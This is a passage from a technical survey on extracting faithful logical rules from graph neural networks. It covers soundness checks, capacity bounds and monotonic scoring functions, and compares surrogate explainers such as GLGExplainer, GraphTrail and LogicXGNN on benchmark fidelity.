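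Renaming the entities in a graph also changes nothing in the predictions of GNNs of this kind except the names. So if a monotonic network derives a fact from a small graph, it must derive the corresponding fact for every copy of that graph inside a larger one, because the rest of the larger graph only adds facts.

A Datalog rule applies to a graph exactly when the graph contains a copy of the rule's body. To find out whether a rule is sound, one can therefore turn the body into a graph, run the network on it and look for the head. The only complication is that two variables can stand for the same entity, which gives the body several possible shapes. The check that Morris and colleagues described in 2025 covers all of them:

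1. List every way of merging the rule's variables, except those that merge two variables separated by an inequality.
2. For each way, put a different constant in place of each remaining variable and collect the body atoms as a dataset.
3. Run the network on that dataset and look for the head.

If the head appears every time, the rule is sound. If it is missing once, that dataset is a counterexample.

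Their example is the rule P1(x, y) ∧ U1(x) → P2(x, y). Its two variables can stay separate or merge, so there are two datasets to try:

| Variables | Dataset | Required prediction |
|---|---|---|
| x and y separate | P1(a, b), U1(a) | P2(a, b) |
| x and y merged | P1(a, a), U1(a) | P2(a, a) |

In a small example, a one-layer network gives each entity two numbers. The first is ReLU(u + n − 1), where u is 1 if the entity has the label U1 and 0 otherwise, and n is the number of P1-edges leaving the entity. The second is always 1. To score P2(s, t), the model multiplies the first number of s by the second number of t, and predicts the link if the result is at least 1.

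In the first dataset, a has the label and one edge, so its numbers are (1, 1), while b has (0, 1). P2(a, b) scores 1 × 1 = 1, and the model predicts this fact. In the second dataset, a's edge leads back to a, which again has (1, 1), so P2(a, a) also scores 1. The rule is sound because any graph that contains P1(s, t) and U1(s) contains a copy of one of these two datasets, and the remaining facts cannot lower the score.

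This last step fails without monotonicity, because a network with a negative weight for some other relation could pass both tests and still violate the rule on a larger graph, just as extra B-neighbours remove a prediction from the A-and-B network described earlier.

The number of tests depends on the number of variables. Three variables can merge in 5 ways (counting the case where all stay separate), four in 15 and ten in 115,975. Maximum aggregation avoids this growth. The 2022 paper proves that for its maximum networks the test with all variables separate is enough, because merging two neighbours cannot lower a maximum. It can lower a sum. Suppose that each A-neighbour adds 0.5 to a node's score and the threshold is 1. The rule

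edge(x, y) ∧ edge(x, z) ∧ A(y) ∧ A(z) → P(x)

passes when y and z are separate and fails when they merge. Adding y ≠ z to the body removes the failing case and makes the rule sound.

### Tree-shaped rules for maximum networks

The check tests a rule that somebody has already written down. A complete rule set also requires a list of candidates that is certain to include every rule needed. For maximum networks, Tena Cucala and colleagues proved that tree-shaped rules are enough. The body of such a rule forms a tree with the head variable at its root, as in

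A(x) ∧ edge(x, y) ∧ edge(x, z) ∧ B(z) → P(x)

The tree can be no deeper than the number of layers, and the size of the network limits how many branches each variable has, so there are finitely many possible rules. Keeping all the rules that pass the soundness check gives a set that is faithful to the network.

Tracing a single prediction backwards shows why. Suppose the network predicts P(ann). In the last layer, the values at ann depend on ann's own previous vector and, for each relation and each vector position, on one neighbour with the largest value at that position. The rule's body gets an atom for the edge to each of these neighbours, and atoms for their labels. Repeating this step for each neighbour, one layer down each time, gives a tree of atoms after as many steps as there are layers. The network reaches the value it had at ann on this tree alone, so the rule with this body and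 the head P(x) passes the check. Every prediction has such a rule, so the set of rules is complete.

Conversely, for any set of tree-shaped rules without inequalities, Tena Cucala and colleagues construct a maximum network that makes the same predictions. The network has one position for each tree-shaped formula up to the required size, whose value is 1 at nodes where the formula matches and 0 elsewhere. For a formula with n parts, the network adds the parts' values and a bias of −(n − 1), so ReLU returns 1 only if every part matches. The last layer then predicts a label wherever the body of a rule for that label matches. These networks and these rules are therefore equally expressive.

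### Sums and capacity

Sum aggregation looks much harder to match with rules, because any number of neighbours can contribute to a node's sum, while a Datalog rule has a fixed number of variables. Tena Cucala and colleagues solve this by proving that beyond a certain number, further neighbours never change a prediction. This is because the sum only has to reach a threshold, no neighbour can lower it, and every neighbour that contributes anything adds at least some minimum amount.

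They call the sufficient number of neighbours the capacity of a layer. To state the result, they define an aggregation that adds only the k largest values. For the values 0, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 5, with k = 3, the result is 5 + 2 + 2 = 9. Setting k to 1 gives the maximum, and removing the limit gives the ordinary sum. Their theorem is that replacing every unlimited sum by a sum of the C largest values, where C is the layer's capacity, leaves the predictions unchanged on every dataset. The formula is

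C = ⌈ (β − b) / (w × ε) ⌉

Here w is the smallest non-zero weight in the layer, b is the lowest bias, and ε is the smallest non-zero value that can occur in the layer below. β is the smallest whole number at which the activation function reaches a target. In the last layer, the target is the prediction threshold. In each earlier layer, it is (β − b)/w, calculated from the layer above. This is the value at which a single neighbour is enough.

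It is not obvious that ε exists, because a sum network can produce infinitely many different values, and an infinite set of positive numbers may have no smallest member, as with 1, ½, ¼ and so on. Tena Cucala and colleagues rule this out by proving that only finitely many of the possible values lie below any given number. Their proof relies on the activation function having no upper limit. They also give an algorithm that lists the possible values in increasing order, so a computer can find ε.

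For example, suppose a network has two layers, zero biases and ReLU. The first layer gives each node 0.5 times the number of its A-neighbours. The second adds up the neighbours' values, multiplies the total by 0.3, and predicts P if the result is at least 1. In the second layer, w is 0.3 and ε is 0.5, so the capacity is 1/0.15 rounded up, which is 7. The target for the first layer is 1/0.3, or about 3.3, so β is 4 and the capacity is 4/0.5 = 8. The formula can overestimate the capacity, which does no harm. Here, 7 would have been enough for the first layer, because a neighbour with seven A-neighbours contributes 3.5 × 0.3 = 1.05.

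This network predicts P(x) when at least seven two-step paths lead from x to nodes labelled A. The seven paths can all go through one neighbour, go through seven different neighbours, or divide among neighbours in 13 other ways. Each division needs its own rule, with inequalities to keep the neighbours distinct. Together the 15 rules are faithful to the network, but each has at least 15 body atoms as well as its inequalities, so an exact translation of a very simple calculation can be long.

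The theorem shows that every monotonic network that uses maxima or sums has a faithful set of tree-shaped rules with inequalities. For networks that use sums, Tena Cucala and colleagues left open which sets of such rules a network can represent.

### The size of the search

The proofs suggest extracting a full rule set by listing all the candidates and checking each one, but this is infeasible for networks of ordinary size. For a network with two layers and vectors of length 50, on a WordNet benchmark with nine relations, the root of a candidate tree can have 900 branches even with maximum aggregation. Each of those can have another 450, so one rule body can contain over 400,000 variables. The 2023 paper's upper bound on the number of trees for this network has about 1.5 million digits. With sum aggregation, the capacity makes the trees even larger. Tena Cucala and colleagues say that a practical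 procedure needs further work, and that they aimed to show that extraction is possible in principle.

In practice, researchers check only short rules. In the 2022 experiments, Tena Cucala and colleagues trained maximum networks on the 12 Freebase, NELL and WordNet benchmarks later used for DRUM. They then found every sound rule with one or two body atoms, leaving out rules that followed from shorter ones. They found 22 rules on one WordNet benchmark and about 90,000 on one Freebase benchmark, with the other counts in between. Many of the rules were sensible, for example that sibling relationships are mutual and that an athlete who led a team also played for it.

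These short rules could replace the networks almost completely, with largely the same precision on the test data and recall only 1.6% lower on average. By comparison, sound rules for DRUM derived less than 7% of that model's predictions. The two measures differ, because recall counts only true predictions, but the contrast is large enough to be good evidence for constraining the network.

The same experiments show that a rule can agree with the network on one dataset without being sound for it. AnyBURL, a system that finds rules by sampling paths in the data, produced 2,812 rules on the first Freebase benchmark. On the test graph, 1,371 of them derived nothing that the network didn't also predict. Of the 252 that were tree-shaped, only 72 were sound for the network.

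The constrained networks had higher accuracy than both DRUM and AnyBURL on three of the four NELL benchmarks, but lower accuracy than DRUM on all four WordNet benchmarks. On the Freebase benchmarks, their recall was only 33% to 41%, mainly because the pair-node encoding has no node for two entities that never occur together in a fact. When Tena Cucala and colleagues removed such pairs from the test questions, recall rose to between 70% and 80%.

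### Scoring functions that keep the guarantee

Scoring functions remove this limit because they can score any two entities. Morris and colleagues worked out which of them preserve monotonicity. To preserve it, a function must never lower a link's score when a number in either entity's vector rises.

RESCAL becomes monotonic when its weights are non-negative, because its score is then a sum of products of non-negative numbers. The same restriction makes DistMult and TuckER monotonic. DistMult is a version of RESCAL that multiplies only matching positions. TuckER builds each relation's weights from a set of numbers shared by all relations, and Morris and colleagues show that it can be rewritten in the form of RESCAL.

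TransE is not monotonic for any choice of parameters. It represents a relation as a vector r and gives a link its best score when h + r equals t, where h and t are the vectors of the two entities. If each vector has one entry and r = 1, then h = 1 and t = 2 give the best score, 0. If a new fact raises h to 2, the distance becomes 1 and the score falls to −1. Changing r cannot prevent this, because h and t enter the distance with opposite signs. RotatE, which rotates h before comparing it with t, has the same problem. Removing the imaginary parts of ComplEx's relation vectors would make it monotonic, but Morris and colleagues considered the resulting model too limited to use.

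The restriction excludes some useful functions. TransE can represent inverse relations and composition, while DistMult gives the same score to parent(ann, bob) and parent(bob, ann). So if a rule for parent(x, y) is sound for a DistMult model, the same rule with parent(y, x) as its conclusion is also sound.

With a monotonic scoring function, every monotonic maximum network again has a faithful set of rules. For sum networks, Morris and colleagues need a RESCAL-type scoring function. This function multiplies the two entities' values, so once one value is large enough, any non-zero value for the other entity, with a non-zero weight, takes the score past the threshold. The capacity argument therefore still works.

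### What happens to composition

The rules for links have an unusual shape. Each body consists of two trees, one for x and one for y, that share no variables. A composition rule such as

R1(x, z) ∧ R2(z, y) → R3(x, y)

doesn't have this shape, because z connects x to y. Morris and colleagues point out that the rule can still be sound, but only if a more general tree-shaped rule subsumes it, meaning that the tree-shaped rule derives everything the composition rule does and possibly more. Their example is

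R1(x, z₁) ∧ R2(z₂, y) → R3(x, y)

in which z₁ and z₂ can be different entities.

An example shows why. Suppose a graph contains only four facts: Ann is the parent of Bob, Bob is the parent of Cal, Dan is the parent of Eve, and Eve is the parent of Fay. Suppose also that the rule parent(x, z) ∧ parent(z, y) → grandparent(x, y) is sound for the model, so that it predicts grandparent(ann, cal). Cal and Fay have identical positions in identical families, so the network gives them the same vector. The scoring function receives only the vectors of the two entities, so grandparent(ann, fay) must get the same score as grandparent(ann, cal). The model therefore wrongly predicts that Ann is the grandparent of Fay, who belongs to an unrelated family. Because the model is monotonic, it makes the same prediction in every larger graph that contains these four facts.

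The tree-shaped rule can keep some of the missing detail. With enough layers, and messages passing in both directions along edges, it could require that x has a grandchild and that y has a grandparent, but it cannot require that they belong to the same family. This limit doesn't depend on non-negative weights, because the argument about identical vectors applies to any GNN that starts from the facts alone and scores a link from two separately computed vectors. A reader who finds the composition rule in a list of sound rules may therefore think that the model has learned what a grandparent is, when the more general rule describes the model better.

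Some of the extracted rules have this disconnected form. For example, one sound rule from a WordNet model derives that a is a hypernym of x (a broader term, as "animal" is for "dog") if x has any part and a is a member of any group.

### Accuracy and rule counts

Morris and colleagues trained networks with two layers and vectors of length 50, with and without the restriction. For the monotonic versions, they set negative weights to zero after every training step. They also gave true facts 50 times their usual importance in training, because otherwise the weights shrank towards zero. The table shows test accuracy in per cent for maximum networks, averaged over five runs. The unrestricted model's accuracy is before the arrow and the monotonic model's is after it. NAM is a scoring function that contains a small neural network.

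| Benchmark | RESCAL | DistMult | TuckER | NAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freebase | 58.8 → 91.0 | 55.6 → 81.9 | 54.4 → 90.5 | 60.5 → 64.0 |
| WordNet | 91.5 → 95.8 | 89.8 → 91.5 | 91.8 → 92.7 | 78.6 → 74.7 |
| NELL | 58.9 → 70.6 | 57.7 → 65.5 | 55.5 → 76.8 | 65.5 → 53.2 |

Every monotonic model except NAM did better than its unrestricted counterpart. This is surprising because the unrestricted network could in principle have learned the same weights. Morris and colleagues suggest that the restriction may prevent overfitting.

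The Freebase comparison is probably less impressive than it looks. The unrestricted RESCAL model accepted 96.5% of the true facts, but only about 55% of the facts it accepted were true. It accepted almost every candidate, which suggests that the threshold chosen on the validation data suited the test data badly. The area under the precision-recall curve, which doesn't depend on a threshold, favoured the unrestricted model by 0.96 to 0.61 on the validation data. The experiments are good evidence that monotonic models can work on these benchmarks, but weaker evidence that the restriction itself improves the models.

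Monotonic RESCAL had the following numbers of sound rules, out of all the rules that Morris and colleagues checked:

| Benchmark | One body atom | Two body atoms |
|---|---|---|
| Freebase | 4,797 of 162,000 | too many to check |
| WordNet | 52 of 405 | 6,488 of 49,572 |
| NELL | 144 of 980 | 30,154 of 186,592 |

Across all models, the search for these rules took 155 seconds on average on an ordinary processor, although the slowest run lasted over three hours. A poor model can also have many sound rules. For the monotonic NAM model on NELL, 970 of the 980 one-atom rules were sound because the model accepted nearly every fact, true or false.

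### Data with exceptions

Many real regularities have exceptions. Most birds fly, but penguins don't. If a monotonic model predicts that something flies because it is a bird, adding the fact that it is a penguin cannot reverse the prediction. Rules without negation have the same limitation. If exceptions are common in the data, a monotonic network is the wrong kind of model, even if rules describe it exactly.

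Morris and colleagues tested a dataset with planted rules, some of which had exceptions. Restricting the RESCAL models reduced accuracy from 78.0% to 73.2% with maximum aggregation and from 78.9% to 62.0% with sum aggregation. On a similar dataset without planted exceptions, accuracy with sum aggregation fell by about 6 points. They describe the losses on such datasets as consistently small, at around 5%, but the results for sum aggregation don't fit that description.

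Defenders of monotonic models can partly answer this objection with the open-world assumption, under which the absence of penguin(tom) from the data doesn't show that Tom is not a penguin. A model that treats missing facts as evidence may be learning from gaps in the data, and its predictions will change as people fill them. This is a good reason to avoid negation when many facts are missing, but a much weaker one when the data are nearly complete.

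A more direct answer allows exceptions in both the network and the rules. Tena Cucala and Cuenca Grau (2024), in *Bridging Max Graph Neural Networks and Datalog with Negation*, keep maximum aggregation but permit negative weights and any activation function. They prove that every such network has an equivalent program in Datalog with negation, where "not Q" holds if Q is absent from the data.

The proof uses the fact that a maximum always returns one of the values it receives, or zero if it receives none. Because the input vectors contain only zeros and ones, each layer can produce only finitely many different values, however large the graph is. The rules can therefore use a new predicate for each possible value, meaning "position i of this node's vector in layer ℓ is α". One group of rules encodes the input, one group for each layer reproduces that layer, and a final group applies the threshold,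 so a network with L layers corresponds to L + 2 rounds of rule application.

Negation is needed to describe the maximum. To establish that the largest value among a node's neighbours is 0.7, a rule has to require that some neighbour has 0.7 and that no neighbour has more. The A-and-B network shows the effect if maxima replace its sums. A node then gets 1 for having any A-neighbour and loses 0.5 for having any B-neighbour, so it reaches the threshold of 1 exactly when it has an A-neighbour and no B-neighbour. Two rules, applied in order, state this:

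edge(x, z) ∧ B(z) → hasB(x)

edge(x, y) ∧ A(y) ∧ not hasB(x) → P(x)

Tena Cucala and Cuenca Grau prove that if the network is monotonic, one can delete every negated atom from their program without changing its final output. The shortened rules may assign a node additional values that are too low, but never one that is too high, so no false prediction passes the threshold. Eliminating the extra predicates then gives ordinary Datalog rules that need a single round.

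The full program is again too large to write out for most networks. With ten labels and nine relations, the first layer alone needs rules for 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of input vectors, or about 10³⁰. Tena Cucala and Cuenca Grau therefore explain one prediction at a time. Their algorithm runs the network on the dataset and stores all the vectors. It then works back through the layers from the predicted fact, finding the neighbours that supplied each maximum and collecting the rules that describe those steps. They report competitive performance on knowledge graph completion and say that these explanations can be extracted efficiently.

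Such an explanation has a narrower guarantee than the full program. By the theorem, the collected rules derive the predicted fact from the dataset in question. Any subset of a sound rule set is also sound if the rules contain no negation, because removing rules can then only remove conclusions, but with negation, removing a rule can add conclusions. If an explanation of P(ann) contained only the second rule above, nothing would derive hasB, so the rule would give the label P even to nodes that have B-neighbours. A reader could trust the explanation for Ann's case but would need the missing rule before applying it to other nodes.

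## The view that rules fitted to a network's behaviour are enough

The guarantees for constrained networks are of little use to someone who already has a trained model with negative weights and mean aggregation. Researchers who build surrogates leave such a model unchanged, run it on a collection of graphs, and search for a small set of rules that gives the same outputs.

*Global Explainability of GNNs via Logic Combination of Learned Concepts* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2022) made an early case for fitting logical rules to a trained network's behaviour. Most explanation tools for GNNs were local. They marked the edges that mattered for one prediction, and a long list of such explanations doesn't describe the model as a whole. The main alternative generated a typical graph for each class. Such a graph cannot show whether the network predicts the class only when two patterns occur together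 or when either one is present, but a logical formula can. Some researchers had designed interpretable networks, but those designs don't explain a network that has already been trained.

Geng, Zhao and colleagues add a practical argument in *LogicXGNN*. Their method needs only the graphs, the final node vectors and the predictions, so the type of network hardly matters. They applied it to four common architectures. Papers on surrogates also usually report how often the rules agree with the network, which gives readers some idea of how far to trust the rules.

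Most of this work concerns classifying whole graphs or single nodes, not link prediction. The methods follow much the same procedure and differ mainly in their atoms, which here are yes-or-no properties of a graph or node. Researchers choose a set of atoms, record which of them hold for each training example and which class the network predicts, and then use a rule learner to fit rules to that record. Because the rules are fitted to the network's predictions and not the true labels, they should reproduce the network's mistakes too.

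### Subgraphs as atoms

GLGExplainer, the method of Azzolin and colleagues, builds on a local explainer in four steps:

1. An existing tool called PGExplainer gives every edge of a training graph a weight for its importance to the network's prediction. GLGExplainer deletes the edges with low weights and keeps the connected pieces that remain.
2. A small additional GNN turns each piece into a vector of ten numbers. During training these vectors gather around a few learned points, called prototypes, and each piece joins the cluster of its nearest prototype.
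3. Each graph gets a row of zeros and ones showing which clusters its pieces belong to.
4. A logic network, which is a small neural network with a readable truth table, learns to predict the GNN's class from these rows. The truth table gives a Boolean formula for each class.

An atom therefore means something like "the graph has a piece in cluster 3", and a person has to look at examples from the cluster to name it.

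Azzolin and colleagues tested the method on BAMultiShapes, a set of 1,000 random graphs with small houses, wheels and grids attached. A graph belongs to class 1 if it has exactly two kinds of shape. The extracted formulas matched this planted rule, except that they also put graphs with all three shapes in class 1. This error came from the network, which had misclassified every training graph of this kind. This is good evidence that fitted rules can reveal something about a network that its designers didn't know. However, the test set contained no graphs with all three shapes, so the reported test fidelity of 96% doesn't cover this case.

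The results on real data were less informative. On Mutagenicity, a dataset of 4,337 molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations in a bacterium, GLGExplainer used two clusters and reached a fidelity of 81%. One cluster contained nitro groups, a known sign of mutagenicity, and the other contained everything else. The formula for non-mutagenic molecules uses only the second cluster, so a chemist learns very little from it. On a third dataset, in which the network distinguishes doctors from nurses by their contacts in a hospital, fidelity was 85%.

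These percentages measure how well the logic network imitates the GNN, not how well the formulas do. Azzolin and colleagues brought the two measures closer by assigning each piece to only one cluster. When they removed this step, the logic network still imitated the GNN well, but the fidelity of the formulas fell to less than half. Rule-learning models such as GLIDR have a similar gap between their soft and hard modes.

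*GraphTrail* (Armgaan, Dalmia and colleagues, 2024) uses computation trees as its atoms and does without the local explainer. These trees are the unfolded neighbourhoods that determine a node's vector in a message-passing network. GraphTrail ranks them by Shapley value, a measure from game theory of how much each one contributes to the prediction, and keeps the most influential. It then uses symbolic regression, a search through candidate formulas, to find a Boolean formula over the remaining trees that matches the GNN's predictions. The software draws each tree as a subgraph for readers.

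### From activations to a tree to a rule

Each atom in LogicXGNN combines the shape of a node's neighbourhood with information from the network's hidden values, namely whether certain positions in the node's final vector exceed a threshold. An earlier paper, *On GNN explanability with activation rules*, had already mined patterns of activation in the hidden layers and then redescribed them in interpretable terms.

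A very small network can illustrate the procedure. Suppose its single layer gives each node the value ReLU(d − 1), where d is the node's number of neighbours, and the network predicts class 1 if the average over all nodes is at least 0.3. There are four training graphs:

| Graph | Node values | Average | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|
| One edge | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two separate edges | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
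| Path of three nodes | 0, 1, 0 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Path of four nodes | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

LogicXGNN first fits a decision tree to the averages. One split is enough, and halfway between 0 and 0.33 is about 0.17. The method then applies this threshold to the individual nodes. The end nodes have the value 0 and are inactive, while the middle nodes have the value 1 and are active. A hash function gives each neighbourhood shape a code, so that nodes with the same shape share a code. Only two atoms occur in the data:

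- p₁: some node has one neighbour and is inactive
- p₂: some node has two neighbours and is active

The first two graphs satisfy only p₁, and the two paths satisfy both p₁ and p₂. A second decision tree, fitted to these rows and the network's predictions, splits on p₂ and gives the rules p₂ → class 1 and not p₂ → class 0.

The last step, called grounding, restates the atoms in terms of the input. In the training graphs, every node with two neighbours is active, so the activation condition seems unnecessary and the first rule becomes "some node has exactly two neighbours → class 1". Geng and colleagues work through a similar case with five graphs and reach the same final rule. In their case, the first tree uses a threshold of 0.18 and six atoms occur.

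On real data, the same shape can occur in both active and inactive nodes. When it does, LogicXGNN fits another decision tree to separate them by the features of the nodes in the neighbourhood. One logical atom from BBBP, a dataset about which molecules can enter the brain, holds in either of two cases. In the first, one position contains exactly one oxygen atom and one group of bonds includes a carbon–oxygen bond. In the second, that position contains no oxygen, and the group includes at least two carbon–oxygen bonds but no carbon–nitrogen bonds. A rule that is short when written with p's can therefore be much longer when written out.

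The method also recovered the planted rule in BAMultiShapes. With a tree of depth 5, two of the clauses stood for "house and wheel" and "wheel and grid". At depth 10, Geng and colleagues found all three pairs. The formula they give as the true rule doesn't exclude graphs with all three shapes, which Azzolin and colleagues had placed in class 0.

### Counting neighbours

Some simple properties, such as having more than 12 nodes, are awkward to express with subgraphs as atoms. *Logical Distillation of Graph Neural Networks* (Pluska, Welke and colleagues, 2024) uses counts instead. An atom has the form "more than n of the neighbours satisfy φ", where φ is a label or a formula the method has already built. Other versions count a node's non-neighbours, or all the nodes in the graph. These formulas have the same expressive power as C², a version of first-order logic that has only two variables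 but can count. GNNs can compute every classifier that C² can express, and others as well.

Pluska and colleagues arrange their decision trees in a sequence. The leaves of one tree define new node labels, and the next tree counts neighbours with those labels. One of their examples uses a graph with four nodes, v₀ to v₃, where v₁ is linked to all the others and v₀ is also linked to v₂. Nodes v₀ and v₃ have the label U. A node passes the first test unless exactly one of its neighbours has the label U, and the formula selects nodes with more than one neighbour that passes. Nodes v₀ to v₃ have 0, 2, 1 and 0 neighbours with the label U, so every node except v₂ passes. The four nodes have 1, 2, 2 and 1 neighbours that pass, so the formula selects v₁ and v₂.

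This layered structure can make a representation much smaller. *Towards Distillation Guarantees under Algorithmic Alignment for Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) proves that a simple decision tree, applied a fixed number of times across a graph, can compute a function that no single decision tree of polynomial size represents. Converting a GNN into one ordinary tree can therefore fail even when the underlying procedure is simple.

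The trees in the sequence use the GNN's node vectors from each layer as a guide, but Pluska and colleagues say they want a good classifier for the data, not a description of the GNN. They report that the trees are about as accurate as the networks, and more accurate when a C² formula defines the true classes. Their most striking rule comes from AIDS, a dataset of molecules, where comparing a graph's number of nodes with 12 classifies over 99% of the graphs correctly. This is a useful discovery about the dataset, but it doesn't show that the GNN relies on size, because any two accurate classifiers will agree on most graphs, whatever features they use.

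Köhler and Heindorf (2024), in *Utilizing Description Logics for Global Explanations of Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks*, work with graphs that have several types of node. They take their rules from description logic, a family of languages for defining classes of things. One of their class expressions begins

B ⊓ ∃to.(D ⊓ ∃to.B ⊓ ∃to.(C ⊓ ∃to.A))

It describes a node of type B that links to a node of type D, which links to another B and to a C that links to an A. As a rule body, this is a tree without inequalities, and rules of this form are enough to describe any monotonic maximum network exactly.

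Köhler and Heindorf differ from the constrained approach in how they judge the expressions. They use two scores. For the first, they build several graphs that satisfy an expression, run the network on them and combine the outputs. The second is fidelity on validation data. The first score resembles the soundness check, but without monotonicity a good result doesn't carry over to larger graphs.

### Rules for nodes in large graphs

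In a citation network, the nodes are papers and the features are often the words they contain. Two papers almost never have identical neighbourhoods, so exact subgraphs make poor atoms. Cavalcante and Rocha's method, AXSGC, uses single words at a given distance instead. It applies only to simple graph convolution (SGC), a kind of GNN with no activation functions between its layers. The score of node v for class c is therefore a weighted sum:

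score(v, c) = Σ a(v, u) × θ(j, c) × x(u, j)

The sum runs over all nodes u within reach and all words j. Here a(v, u) measures how strongly u influences v, θ(j, c) is the learned weight of word j for class c, and x(u, j) is 1 if u contains word j and 0 otherwise.

For each node, the method looks for a minimal set of word occurrences that is enough to keep the prediction. Suppose there is one rival class, and four occurrences contribute 3, 2, 1 and −1.5 to the predicted class's lead. The algorithm tries releasing each occurrence in turn and checks whether the prediction survives the worst case, in which released helpful words disappear and released harmful ones stay. Without the 3, the lead is still 2 + 1 − 1.5 = 1.5, so the algorithm releases it. Releasing the 2 as well would leave 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the 2 has to stay. The 1 can go, since 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, and so can the −1.5, since the worst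 case already counts it. The minimal set is the occurrence worth 2.

The proof for this set covers only deletions. As long as the occurrence worth 2 remains, removing any of the other words cannot change the prediction. Adding a word with a large negative contribution could change it, and a new citation would change the influence numbers.

Cavalcante and Rocha turn the minimal sets into atoms of the form "word j is in v's minimal set, at a node k steps away", and fit one decision tree with a maximum depth of 12 to these atoms. In the synthetic BAShapes graph, the features are node degrees (numbers of neighbours) instead of words. The rule that covers the most nodes, 280 of 700, assigns a node to the random part of the graph if its minimal set includes its own high degree and doesn't include a neighbour of degree two. The minimal sets are much larger in real data, with a median of 32 occurrences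 in the Cora citation network and a maximum of 45,288 in the PubMed citation network.

A serious drawback of the atoms is that one cannot apply the rules to a new node until the network has classified it. A node's minimal set consists of evidence for the class the network predicts, so one has to run the network to find the set. Some of the measured fidelity may also come from the atoms, which can reveal the prediction, rather than from the rules.

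GnnXemplar (Armgaan, Jain and colleagues, 2025) produces rules in ordinary English. It first chooses representative nodes, or exemplars, for each class. Node A covers node B if both have the same predicted class and A is among B's k nearest neighbours, measured by the distance between their vectors. The algorithm repeatedly adds the node that covers the most uncovered nodes, which guarantees at least 63% of the best possible coverage for the same number of exemplars.

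A large language model then writes a rule for each exemplar as a short Python function, based on summaries of some nodes that the exemplar covers and some that it doesn't. After each attempt, the system sends back the nodes that the function got wrong, and the language model revises the function until it is accurate enough or the system reaches a limit on attempts. The language model then translates the function into English. A node belongs to a class if it satisfies the rule for any of the class's exemplars. One rule for Cora identifies papers on neural networks by terms such as "backpropagation" and links to other papers on neural networks.

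The summaries include the GNN's predicted classes for nearby nodes, so these rules can also depend on the network's own output. The fidelity scores apply only to the Python code, so a reader has to trust that the English translation is accurate.

Armgaan, Jain and colleagues describe a case where extracted rules exposed a network's mistake. In the Questions dataset, inactive users are mostly linked to active ones, but the extracted rule for inactive users described links to other inactive users. The researchers checked the network's predictions and found that it had labelled the neighbours of inactive users as inactive too. They also asked 60 people to compare text explanations with subgraphs, and participants preferred the text in 200 of 300 comparisons. The study did not test whether either format helped people predict what the network would do.

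Some fitted rules are meant to capture much less than any of these. *ARM-Explainer* (Sharman and Hassini, 2025) studies a GNN that searches for the largest group of nodes in which every pair is linked. It fits association rules, which retailers use to find products that people buy together, and its atoms are ranges of node features. The eight best rules had a median confidence of 0.49, so a typical one was right in about half of the cases it covered. Their median lift was 2.42, meaning that the predicted outcome was 2.42 times as common in those cases as in general. Such rules can help identify influential features, but they don't describe what the network computes.

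### Comparisons and who ran them

Geng and colleagues compared LogicXGNN with GLGExplainer and GraphTrail on five datasets, using two measures of fidelity. For "internal" fidelity, they applied a formula to the method's own concepts, such as clusters or computation trees. For "grounded" fidelity, they searched each test graph for the subgraphs that the method shows to the reader, then applied the formula to the result. The table gives both as percentages, except for LogicXGNN, which has only the grounded figure.

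| Dataset | GLGExplainer, internal | GLGExplainer, grounded | GraphTrail, internal | GraphTrail, grounded | LogicXGNN, grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAMultiShapes | 57.5 | 31.1 | 84.7 | 79.8 | 82.7 |
| BBBP | 52.5 | no rules | 97.2 | 50.0 | 85.3 |
| Mutagenicity | 62.2 | 39.0 | 73.9 | 65.9 | 81.4 |
| NCI1 | 58.1 | 9.6 | 68.7 | 60.0 | 73.8 |
| IMDB | 53.5 | 0.0 | 66.7 | 35.4 | 74.2 |

GraphTrail's score on BBBP depends heavily on the measure used. Its formula agreed with the network on 97.2% of molecules when Geng and colleagues applied it to computation trees. But none of the subgraphs GraphTrail displayed was a valid piece of a molecule, so they matched nothing in the test set. Every molecule therefore fell into the same class by default, which gives a score of 50% when both classes have equal weight.

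Geng and colleagues traced the invalid subgraphs to an error in GraphTrail's published code, which matches the nodes in two lists by position even though the lists can order them differently. GraphTrail's designers acknowledged the error but replied that it doesn't affect fidelity, because they measure fidelity on the trees. This is a fair defence of the formula, but not of the pictures a chemist would read. Correcting the error might also make GraphTrail do much better on the grounded measure.

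Geng and colleagues describe their GLGExplainer results as largely consistent with the original paper, but their internal fidelity was 57.5% on BAMultiShapes and 62.2% on Mutagenicity, compared with the 96% and 81% that Azzolin and colleagues reported. The public code lacked the part that produces local explanations, so Geng and colleagues had to rebuild it, and they report that the results depended heavily on settings and random seeds. The low scores may therefore reflect the difficulty of reproducing the method rather than an inability of the method to work.

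Geng and colleagues also summarise LogicXGNN as 10 to 100 times faster than existing methods. Their running times, in seconds, support this for GraphTrail but not for GLGExplainer on the three sets of molecules:

| Dataset | GLGExplainer | GraphTrail | LogicXGNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAMultiShapes | 310 | 2,540 | 20 |
| BBBP | 360 | 5,650 | 140 |
| Mutagenicity | 730 | 20,050 | 610 |
| NCI1 | 880 | 24,070 | 440 |
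| IMDB | 330 | 1,070 | 20 |

LogicXGNN's advantage is clearer on large collections. It processed about 203,000 Reddit discussion threads in a little over an hour, with a fidelity of 87.4%, while the other two methods did not finish within 12 hours. On a similar collection from Twitch, its fidelity was only 59.7%.

For node classification, Cavalcante and Rocha compared their method with LogicXGNN on the same SGC networks and with the same maximum tree depth. Each cell gives their result first and LogicXGNN's second:

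| Dataset | Fidelity (%) | Number of rules | Conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAShapes | 100.0 / 100.0 | 6 / 4 | 2.5 / 1.8 |
| Cora | 90.7 / 78.6 | 77 / 318 | 8.1 / 9.4 |
| Citeseer | 83.5 / 76.6 | 72 / 445 | 9.5 / 9.6 |
| PubMed | 99.9 / 69.7 | 31 / 153 | 4.2 / 7.6 |

LogicXGNN produced usable rules here, but far more of them. Its designers had only sketched how to extend it to nodes, so this was not its strongest setting. The PubMed row should be read with some caution because Cavalcante and Rocha also report 99.9% accuracy for the network itself, which is unusually high for that benchmark.

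Armgaan, Jain and colleagues tested GLGExplainer on node classification by cutting out each node's neighbourhood and treating it as a separate graph. It produced a working formula on only two of the eight datasets:

| Dataset | Nodes | GnnXemplar fidelity (%) | GLGExplainer fidelity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 83 | no formula |
| Citeseer | 3,327 | 92 | no formula |
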